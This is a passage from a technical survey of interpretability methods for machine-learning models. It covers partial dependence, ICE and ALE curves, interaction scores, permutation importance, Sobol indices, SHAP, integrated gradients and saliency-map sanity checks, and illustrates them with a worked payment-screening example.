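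Rao argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones, but Bassan and colleagues' results show that a simpler explanation is not always easier to find. The results also suggest a use for exact surrogates that are too large to read. Once an analyst has converted a forest into an exact tree, a computer can quickly determine which features the forest depends on, even if the tree has 567 leaves. The conversion may take exponential time and produce an exponentially large tree, so the method is practical only for forests small enough to convert.

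## Inspecting a model with feature-effect curves

Most forests and networks in use are too large to copy exactly in a readable form. An analyst can still find out how the output changes with one feature, and usually plots the result as a curve, with the feature's values on the horizontal axis and an average of the model's outputs on the vertical axis. This requires only query access to the model and a set of cases. The curve is easier to read than a tree, but to interpret it correctly, the reader must know which outputs were averaged.

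### Partial dependence

The oldest curve of this kind still in wide use is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman (2001) introduced in *Greedy Function Approximation*. To draw one for age in a bank's loan model, the analyst takes the records of past applicants, changes every applicant's age to 20, and leaves income and all other features as they are. The average of the model's outputs on these altered records is the height of the curve at 20. The analyst then repeats the calculation for 25, 30 and so on. For a feature $j$ set to the value $v$,

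$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(v,\, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ stands for the other features of case $i$. With 10,000 applicants and 50 ages, the curve takes 500,000 runs of the model.

Friedman rejected the simpler method of averaging the outputs for applicants who really are 20, then for those who really are 25, because these groups also differ in other ways. If older applicants earn more and the model uses only income, the simpler average still rises with age, whereas the partial dependence curve is flat. When a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, partial dependence recovers each effect exactly, apart from a constant.

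The payment screen passes a payment when the card and the delivery address are both home or both foreign, so the effect of each country depends on the other. Suppose "pass" is coded as 1 and "block" as 0, and all four combinations of countries are equally common. If the analyst changes every card to a home card, the average is 0.5, because the screen passes only the half of the payments with a home delivery address. Changing every card to a foreign one also gives 0.5, and so does setting the delivery country to either value. Both curves are therefore flat, as they would be for a screen that ignored the countries and tossed a coin, even though the two features together determine every decision.

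A plot of both features at once would reveal the rule, because it shows the average prediction for each combination of their values. Friedman drew such plots for a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals. Gallium had very little effect on the prediction when zirconium was at its lowest, but its effect grew as zirconium rose. But 20 features form 190 pairs, and plotting them all at 50 values per feature with 10,000 cases would take 4.75 billion model runs. *Woodelf++* (2026) presents a faster algorithm for collections of decision trees, and notes that scikit-learn, a widely used software library, computes these plots the slow way.

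### One curve for each case

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposes leaving out the averaging and drawing a separate line for each case. Each line, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows how the output for that case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. As the card changes from home to foreign, the line falls from 1 to 0 for a payment with a home delivery address and rises from 0 to 1 for a payment with a foreign one. The lines cross, which shows that the effect of the card depends on another feature, a relationship statisticians call an interaction.

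Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the method on 1,000 artificial cases. For each one-unit increase in one feature, the outcome rose by 5 if a second feature was zero or above and fell by 5 otherwise. They trained boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) on these cases. In the partial dependence curve, the first feature appeared to have no meaningful effect, but the ICE lines clearly split into a rising group and a falling group.

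On real data the lines often start at different heights, which makes their slopes hard to compare. The analyst can subtract each line's starting value so that they all begin at zero. The lines then coincide if the feature has no interactions in the model. Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a random forest that predicted house prices in districts of Boston. The average curve for the age of the houses was nearly flat, but the centred lines spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the lines by number of rooms suggested that they spread because the predicted price rose with age in districts with larger homes and fell with age in the others.

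*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends showing ICE lines beside a partial dependence plot, or drawing separate plots for subgroups. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, which describes models that estimate how likely patients are to have surgery, gives an example where this could help. Stiff ankles may be a reason to lengthen the calf muscle, but the strength of that reason may depend on the patient's age. A partial dependence plot for ankle motion would not show this because it averages over age.

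Thousands of ICE lines can merge into a solid block. Regional methods, such as REPID and GADGET, divide the cases into groups whose lines have similar shapes and draw one average curve per group. For the payment screen, dividing the payments by delivery country gives one falling and one rising curve, which together show the whole rule. That split gives no gain under an ordinary tree learner's criterion, but here it removes all the variation between the lines in each group. The result resembles a small surrogate tree with a curve in each leaf.

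### Measuring an interaction

Checking every plot by eye is slow when there are many features, so analysts also use scores. The best known is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) defined in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It compares the partial dependence on two features together with the sum of their separate curves. Shift all three functions so that their averages are zero, and write $\text{PD}_{jk}$ for the joint one. Then

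$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[\text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \text{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \text{PD}_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i \text{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}.$$

The score is 0 if the two features do not interact. For the payment screen, the separate curves are zero everywhere once shifted, so the numerator equals the denominator and the score is 1. This means the joint effect is entirely an interaction.

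Computing the score for one pair of features can take about three million model runs with only 1,000 cases, because each of the three functions is calculated for every case, and each calculation averages over all the cases. Using a random subset is faster, but *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) warns that it makes the score unstable.

A high score can also reflect a trivial interaction. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test on artificial data in which only the first two features interacted. The H-statistic did not identify that pair and gave its highest scores to two other pairs, whose four features had no effect on the outcome. This probably happened because the statistic divides by a pair's joint effect, so even a tiny interaction can score high if the pair hardly affects the output. Friedman and Popescu had pointed out that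 the score does not measure how much an interaction matters to the model as a whole, and suggested dividing by the variation in all the model's outputs instead.

They also warned that a model can contain interactions that do not exist in the world. When two features are closely correlated, a learning algorithm can represent a curved effect of one as an interaction between both, with little change in accuracy. To see how high the score gets by chance, they generated artificial data without interactions, retrained the model on it many times and recomputed the score each time. An outsider with only query access cannot retrain the model, but does not need this test if they only want to know how the model treats people, because an interaction in the model affects its decisions whether or not it reflects anything real.

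Selbæk and Hammer add single-feature curves together to form a predictor, which provides a check on all the features at once. They proved that if the features are independent, the sum of a model's partial dependence curves matches the model at least as closely as any other sum of single-feature curves. Any variation in the outputs that this sum fails to reproduce must then come from interactions. For the payment screen with equally common combinations, all the variation comes from interactions. The proof doesn't hold when features are related. On the real datasets, sums built from other explanations reproduced the model better than the partial dependence sum in 48% of comparisons.

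### Correlated features and impossible cases

If the two countries match in 90% of payments, and home and foreign are still equally common, the screen passes 90% of home-card payments and 90% of foreign-card payments. But both partial dependence curves stay at 0.5. When the analyst changes every card to a home card, half of the payments still have a foreign address, so mismatched pairs make up half of the altered payments instead of a tenth. Trepan creates unusual inputs in a similar way when it draws each feature separately.

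A partial dependence plot changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, which can create cases unlike any in the training data. The model's outputs for these cases can be almost arbitrary. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) uses heart data in which older patients reach a lower maximum heart rate in a stress test. A plot for age would include 80-year-olds with the heart rates of young adults. Altered cases may also be physically impossible. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) discusses models that infer an atmosphere's composition from its spectrum. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the values at 4.2 and 4.4 are also high. Raising only the value at 4.3 produces a spectrum that no atmosphere could have. ICE lines have the same problem because they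 use the same altered cases.

A small experiment in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how two nearly equal features can distort a partial dependence curve. Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to 200 cases in which the outcome was exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$. No case combined a low $x_1$ with a high $x_2$, and the tree's outputs for such combinations were much too high. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ included these outputs, so its left end was also much too high. Averaging over real cases near each value, the alternative Friedman had rejected, did no better because it gave almost the same curve for both features, each a mixture of the two effects.

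### Accumulated local effects

Apley's remedy is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which changes each case only slightly. To draw one for age in a heart disease model, the analyst first divides the range of ages into intervals, usually with equal numbers of patients. Suppose one interval runs from 60 to 65. The analyst takes only the patients in that interval, runs the model on each of them twice, with the age set to 60 and then to 65, and averages the differences. Patients of about that age have realistic heart rates for both values. The analyst does this for every interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. With intervals $I_1, I_2, \dots$ that end at $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and with $n_k$ cases in interval $I_k$, the height of the curve at $z_m$ is

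$$\text{ALE}_j(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \bigl[\, b(z_k, r_i) - b(z_{k-1}, r_i) \,\bigr] - \text{constant}.$$

Subtracting two predictions for the same patient removes the influence of the other features. For the outcome $x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving the effect of $x_1$. On Apley's tree, the ALE curves for both features were close to the true line and parabola.

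ALE is also faster than partial dependence. It runs the model twice per case, regardless of the number of intervals, whereas partial dependence runs it once per case for every point on the curve. On census records of 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. For a pair of features, ALE took 15 seconds and partial dependence took 35 minutes. The two methods gave nearly identical plots on these data, so correlated features do not always visibly distort a partial dependence plot.

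The main drawback of ALE is that its curves are harder to interpret. Each step uses different people, so the difference between the curve at 30 and at 80 does not show how the model's prediction would change for anyone whose recorded age changed by 50 years. Plots for pairs of features can also mislead, because they show only the interaction and leave out each feature's separate effect. In the census example, the pair plot fell by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as weekly working hours went from 35 to 80. Once Apley added the separate effect of hours, the model's score for a high income rose by about 0.6 over the same range.

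With a strong interaction, even the direction of an ALE curve can be arbitrary. *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) gives a version for features with two values, which averages the effect of switching to the second value over the cases that start at the first. In the payment screen with 90% matching countries, changing all home cards to foreign moves nine tenths of these payments from pass to block and one tenth from block to pass. The pass rate falls by 0.8, so the curve puts foreign cards 0.8 below home cards. If the analyst starts with the foreign cards and changes them to home, the pass rate again falls by 0.8, and the curve puts home cards 0.8 below foreign ones. Both calculations correctly find that changing the card usually gets a payment blocked, but neither country is better than the other.

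Apley discusses a similar model, which multiplies two correlated features. The partial dependence curve for each feature is flat, while the ALE curve is a parabola. Apley doubts that either curve means much on its own and advises looking at the interaction first. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) extends ALE to importance scores that include interactions among any number of features, which a plot of one or two features cannot show.

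### Tests against a known effect

Researchers can measure a curve's error only when they know the true effect, so they test the methods on artificial data. In a second experiment, Apley added noise to the outcome $x_1 + x_2^2$ and trained a small neural network on each of 50 fresh samples. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in cross-validation, almost as much as the noise allowed, so checking their accuracy on realistic cases would not have revealed the errors in the partial dependence curves.

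Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. One of their settings had two features with a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome

$$x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2^2 + x_1 x_2$$

plus noise. They compared each curve with the one that the same method gives for the true function. These targets differ. For $x_1$, the true partial dependence curve is the straight line $x_1$, and the true ALE curve works out as $x_1 + 0.45(x_1^2 - 1)$. The comparison thus shows how well each method hits its own target, and leaves open which target is the more useful one.

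For well-tuned boosted trees trained on 10,000 cases, the systematic error for $x_1$ was about 0.42 with partial dependence and 0.05 with ALE. The partial dependence error is large, since the true curve has a standard deviation of 1. It was about 0.54 with 1,250 cases, so more data helped only a little. But when Heiß and colleagues replaced the trees with a model made of smooth curves and smooth pairwise interactions, the partial dependence error at 10,000 cases was only about 0.02. This model evidently continued the pattern correctly into regions without data, which trees cannot do. Correlation between features is therefore a reason to suspect a partial dependence curve, but the size of the error depends on the model.

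ALE did worse when data were scarce, because each interval then contains few cases. Heiß and colleagues deliberately overfitted boosted trees to a sample of 1,250 cases and drew the curves from the 250 cases they had held back. For $x_2$, the mean squared error was 0.60 with ALE and 0.39 with partial dependence. They found that drawing the curves from the training data instead added no noticeable bias and gave more cases to average over, so they consider this safe and often preferable.

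*NObSP* (2026) proposes another way to split a neural network's output into effects of single features, and it lists further weaknesses of ALE. Small numerical errors build up as ALE adds the differences together, and the resulting curve is made of steps that do not extend beyond the observed range.

### What a curve establishes

These experiments measure how far a curve is from the true relationship in the data. A partial dependence curve still describes the model exactly at every point the analyst computed, however correlated the features are. Apley's tree does give high outputs for low $x_1$ and high $x_2$, but an average that includes such outputs may not describe realistic cases.

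If a partial dependence curve is not flat, the model must use the feature, because only that feature changes between points. A flat curve is very weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, as the payment screen shows. A full set of flat ICE lines is much stronger evidence, because it means that no tested change to that feature alone alters the output for any of the cases.

Unrealistic inputs are useful for inspecting a model. For example, the shop's screening model ignores the billing currency, which always matches the card country in the shop's records. An ICE plot for the currency would be flat for every payment, because the analyst changes the currency and keeps the card country fixed. An analyst using only realistic inputs could not separate the effects of the two features.

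Feature-effect curves do not establish what causes what in the world. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates this with a formula that estimates how many hours a student studied from the student's grade. The estimate rises with the grade, but a teacher who adds a few points does not change how long the student studied. The paper also describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their death rate. A curve for asthma would describe that model correctly but could mislead a doctor into sending such patients home.

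Zhao and Hastie noticed, however, that the formula for partial dependence is identical to one that Judea Pearl derived in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. The curve therefore estimates a feature's causal effect on the outcome if three conditions hold: the model predicts well, the other features account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and none of those other features is a consequence of the feature. Age in the heart data fails the last condition if ageing lowers the maximum heart rate, because the curve holds the heart rate fixed and leaves out that part of the effect. An analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether these conditions hold. Zhao points out that the condition about common causes is met automatically for effects on the model's own output, since that output depends only on inputs the analyst sets.

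Some engineers draw the curves from a fast emulator of a slow simulation, which puts the curves one more step away from the real world. Equally accurate emulators can give different explanations, so *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing explanations across emulators, and with the original simulation, before relying on them.

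Zhao and Hastie's study of air pollution and house prices in Boston shows how much we must assume to interpret a curve causally. They trained three kinds of model on data from 506 areas. The curves suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices drop. To interpret this as the effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution does not influence any of the other features, such as the crime rate, and that no unrecorded factor affects both pollution and prices. They considered the first assumption quite reasonable, but left open whether the drop was causal.

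## Inspecting a model with feature-importance scores

Few people will read a separate curve for each of several hundred features, so analysts often summarize each feature with a single importance score. But "importance" can mean how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature, how much of the variation in the outputs comes from it, or how much it contributed to one prediction. These three quantities can differ widely for the same model.

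### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when a feature no longer carries any information. The analyst takes cases with known answers, shuffles the column for one feature so that each case gets its value from another case at random, and runs the model again without retraining it. For feature $j$,

$$\text{PI}_j = \text{accuracy of } b \text{ on the original cases} - \text{accuracy of } b \text{ with column } j \text{ shuffled}.$$

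Suppose that all four combinations of card country and delivery country are equally common and that the payment screen is 100% accurate. When the analyst shuffles the card countries, about half the payments get a different card country. Each of those changes flips the output, so accuracy falls to 50% and the importance of the card country is 0.5. The delivery country also scores 0.5. Shuffling both columns also lowers accuracy to 50%, a drop of only 0.5, although the two scores add up to 1.

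An analyst who has no true labels can compare the model's outputs after shuffling a feature with its original outputs, to measure how much the outputs depend on that feature. When features are correlated, shuffling creates unrealistic combinations of values, as partial dependence does.

A feature-importance score describes one model, and an equally accurate model may rely on other features. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) therefore propose reporting the range of a feature's importance across all models of a given type that predict well. They calculated such ranges for race and sex using criminal records from Broward County. The ranges can give some idea of how much a secret model relies on these features, if it resembles the models they studied.

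### Variance-based sensitivity

Engineers who study simulations often want to know how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. The first-order Sobol index of feature $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{\text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\,b(X) \mid X_j\,]\bigr)}{\text{Var}\bigl(b(X)\bigr)}.$$

The numerator measures how much the average output varies with the value of the feature. If the features are independent, the index is the share of the variance due to that feature alone, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains. The indices for single features and for all their interactions then add up to 1.

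The payment screen passes half of all payments whatever the card country, so the index for the card country is 0. The index for the delivery country is also 0 for the same reason, and all the variance comes from the interaction between the two. A second measure, the total index, adds up a feature's own share and the shares of all interactions that involve it, so both countries score 1. The total index is closely related to permutation importance. When features are independent and the model's outputs serve as the labels, shuffling a feature produces a mean squared error of twice its total index times the output variance. For the screen this is $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.5$, the same as the loss of accuracy from shuffling.

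When features are correlated, the variance no longer divides neatly among them. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed dividing it with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for sharing a payoff among players. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Owen defined the payoff of a group of features $J$ as $\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_J])$, where $Y$ is the output. For the screen, each country alone explains none of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so each receives half.

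### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the Shapley value to explain single predictions, and called their method SHAP. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in a set $S$ keep the values they have in case $x$ and all other features take values from the data. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \text{ without } j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

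This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much revealing feature $j$ changes the average output, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

Suppose a payment has a card and a delivery address that are both from the home country. Before either country is known, the average output is 0.5. Revealing the card's country first leaves the average at 0.5, and then revealing the address's country raises it to 1, so the card contributes 0 and the address 0.5. In the opposite order the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each country a Shapley value of 0.25. These two values and the starting average of 0.5 add up to the output of 1.

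SHAP commonly fills in the missing features in one of two ways. The usual method, interventional SHAP, draws them without regard to the features already fixed. Observational SHAP draws them from cases that match the fixed features. The two methods give different scores if the billing currency always matches the card country. Interventional SHAP gives the currency a value of 0, because the screen ignores it. Observational SHAP gives the currency and the card country one twelfth each and the delivery country one third, because knowing the currency is equivalent to knowing the card country. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which observational SHAP gave high scores to completely irrelevant features.

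### Gradients and integrated gradients

An analyst with access to a neural network's internals can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. This is quick even for images with many thousands of pixels. However, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to a particular input. If the output has already levelled off, the gradient is near zero even for a feature that changed the output a lot before that point.

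Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial b\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for $x$ and for the baseline. In practice, the analyst approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps.

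The result depends on the baseline. The payment screen has no gradient because its features take only two values, but the formula $1 - a - d + 2ad$ extends it smoothly to values in between, where $a$ is the card country, $d$ the delivery country, 1 is home and 0 is foreign. For a payment with both countries home, the scores are:

| Baseline | Card country | Delivery country |
|---|---|---|
| Both foreign | 0 | 0 |
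| Home card, foreign delivery | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway between home and foreign | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three rows are correct, but each explains a different comparison. For instance, when both countries are foreign, the baseline also passes, so there is no difference between the outputs to explain.

The straight line can also cross regions that have little to do with the input. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) shows on simple two-dimensional functions that such regions leave "shadows" in the scores of distant points. Sundararajan and colleagues had justified their method partly by arguing that it was the only one to meet certain requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later proved that the method is unique under four corrected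 sets of requirements, but none of these results determines which baseline to use.

### Why the scores differ

The card country and the delivery country play identical roles in the payment screen, yet their shared score ranges from 0 to 0.5.

| Score | Each country's score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | Accuracy lost without the feature, over all payments |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | Share of the variance due to the feature alone |
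| Shapley value, both countries home | 0.25 | Share of one output's difference from the average |

The whole effect comes from the interaction between the two countries. Permutation importance counts the interaction in full for both countries, because shuffling either one destroys the match. The first-order index leaves the interaction out, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the countries.

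None of these scores is enough to identify the screen's rule. A screen that passed only mismatched payments would have the same permutation importances and Sobol indices. Its Shapley values would have the opposite sign, but a different model can have the same Shapley values as the original screen for a given payment. For example, a model could start at zero and add half a point for each home country. Like the original screen, it would give a payment with both countries home an output of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.25 for each country. If both countries change to foreign, this model's output falls to 0, whereas the original screen still passes the payment.

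### Features that stand in for others

All of these scores except the observational Shapley values can miss a feature that affects the outputs only through other features. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postal codes, which correlated closely with race. Shuffling the race column would not change a lender's decisions, because race is not an input to the model.

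Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, proposed a test for such cases. The analyst changes the other features as little as possible until none of them can predict the feature under investigation, then measures the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{indirect influence of } j = \text{accuracy on the original data} - \text{accuracy on the altered data}.$$

Suppose an analyst wants to remove information about sex from income. If the 70th percentile of income is 30,000 for women and 40,000 for men, the analyst assigns an income of 35,000 to everyone at that percentile of their own group. Doing this at every percentile gives both groups the same income distribution and keeps each person's rank within their group. The test requires only query access to the model and a dataset that includes the feature in question.

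Shuffling the billing currency has no effect on the payment screen. Making home and foreign cards equally common for each currency removes the information about currency from the card country, and accuracy then falls to 50%. This shows that the screen relies on information that the currency also carries, but not that the screen or its designers use the currency. Any other feature that follows the card country would get the same score.

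Adler and colleagues compared their test with GoldenEye, which shuffles values, on a decision tree that predicted high incomes from US census data. When GoldenEye shuffled sex or race, none of the tree's outputs changed. In their own test, removing information about sex from the other features reduced agreement with the original outputs to 87%, and removing information about race reduced it to 92%. But some of this reduction may be a side effect of altering so much data, because removing the census survey weight, which is not a personal characteristic, reduced agreement even further, to 83%.

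The test can also miss influence because it alters one feature at a time. Suppose a shop's screen blocks every traveller, and travellers are exactly the customers whose card and delivery countries differ. Suppose also that home cards are equally common among travellers and other customers, as are home addresses. Neither country alone indicates who is a traveller, so the test changes nothing and reports that being a traveller has no influence. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working feature by feature cannot guarantee the removal of all influence.

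### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, does not reliably support two conclusions that people often draw from the scores: that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that a feature with a score of zero makes no difference.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on the baseline data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that the feature can take many values, that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including simple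 ones made of straight pieces. Neural networks normally meet the last condition.

A loan model that uses only income illustrates the main idea of the proof. Suppose an applicant who earns 40,000 gets a score of 0.6, and the average score is 0.5. Every complete and linear method must then give income an attribution of 0.1. The model's score could be rising or falling with income around 40,000, because in either case its scores at distant incomes can bring the average to 0.5. A user who sees only the 0.1 cannot tell whether the score rises or falls there.

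Now take any test that uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it is certain to recognize one kind, whichever model of that kind it meets, and its specificity is the same rate for the other kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such test can guarantee a better result than guessing.

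This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

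Part of the problem is that SHAP scores account for the difference between one output and the average, which may have little to do with what happens when a feature changes slightly. Someone who wants to know the effect of a small change can make it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a model whose output changes slowly enough, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would never raise a false alarm and would catch more than 90% of real effects.

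The theorem does not apply to the payment screen, because its features have only two values each. Eight possible pass-or-block rules based on two countries pass a payment when both countries are home. If all combinations are equally common, only one of the eight gives Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25 for that payment, so a user who knew this could work out the rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a general theory in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions that the output alone leaves possible. They proved that SHAP is uninformative when the model may be a decision tree of any size, but informative when the tree's depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions in general, but informative if the function is known to change slowly and bend little.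 A developer who publishes attributions could therefore make them more useful by also publishing a guarantee that the model stays within limits like these.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the programming language Lean, that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs. One run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first feature, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked.

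### Scrambling the network's weights

For images, analysts usually display the scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing, but so does the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it had to memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

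Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which produces a coarse map using gradients from a late layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, gave almost the same maps even after every weight had become random. Integrated gradients fell between the two. The bird's outline remained visible, but the positive and negative scores were soon unrelated to the original ones. The outline persists because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the photograph itself remains visible in the map.

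In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images could explain the failure. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, both a trained and an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so a correct map would highlight it in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld instead put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed the check, as did plain gradients.

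Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise does very well in the test because it never resembles the original map, so the test favours noisy methods. Also, when only the later layers are random, the earlier ones still determine which parts of the image the network can respond to, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When the researchers blurred image regions in order of their scores, guided backpropagation did much better than plain or integrated gradients at finding the regions that affected the output.

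The objection about later layers does not explain why guided backpropagation's maps changed little even after the whole network was randomized. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that the method can respond to what a network has learned. But on ordinary photographs of one centred object, a user still could not tell from the map whether the network had learned anything.

Recent work treats the tests as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied weight randomization to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and every method's maps collapsed once the whole network was random. It concludes that passing the tests is necessary but does not establish scientific validity. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the same position.

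### From single predictions to the whole model

Shapley values explain one prediction at a time, but researchers often average them into a summary of the whole model. Because positive and negative values would cancel out, they usually average the sizes and ignore the signs:

$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|.$$

In the payment screen, each country has a value of 0.25 for every payment that passes and −0.25 for every payment that the screen blocks, so the average size is 0.25 for both. The model that adds half a point for each home country has the same averages, because averaging the sizes discards the signs, which can differ between the two models. For a home card with a foreign address, the screen gives −0.25 and −0.25, while the additive model gives 0.25 and −0.25.

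Many scientists use the averages to decide which features they can ignore, but even an average of zero does not justify this. Suppose a shop's records contain only payments with matching countries, half of them home and half foreign, and that its model produces these scores:

| Card country | Delivery country | Score | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0.6 | Yes |
| Foreign | Foreign | 0.4 | Yes |
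| Foreign | Home | 0.9 | No |
| Home | Foreign | 0.7 | No |

Changing only the card country always moves the score by 0.3. Yet its Shapley value is 0 for every payment in the records, because its effects in the two possible orders cancel out. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a more troubling example, in which the feature whose Shapley values are all zero also affects the model's output among the recorded cases.

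Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data separately before calculating the Shapley values. For the shop, this adds the two missing combinations and raises the average for the card country from 0 to 0.075. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if the average is zero on the shuffled data, the model does not use the feature for any combination of values that occur in the records. They also proved that a small average means a small effect, even when the analyst uses KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation. However, the averages now include combinations that may never occur, so a feature can appear important because of its effect on impossible cases.

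In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured what averaging loses in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They split the model's internal activity into 32,768 components, trained small classifiers to recognize positive film reviews from these components, and used SHAP to score each component's contribution. They then switched components off one at a time and measured the change in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

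For components that were active in a given sentence, the table shows the average correlation between the scores and the measured effects.

| Classifier | What the scores predict | Scores for the single sentence | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Direction of the effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Linear | Size of the effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network | Direction of the effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |
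| Neural network | Size of the effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |

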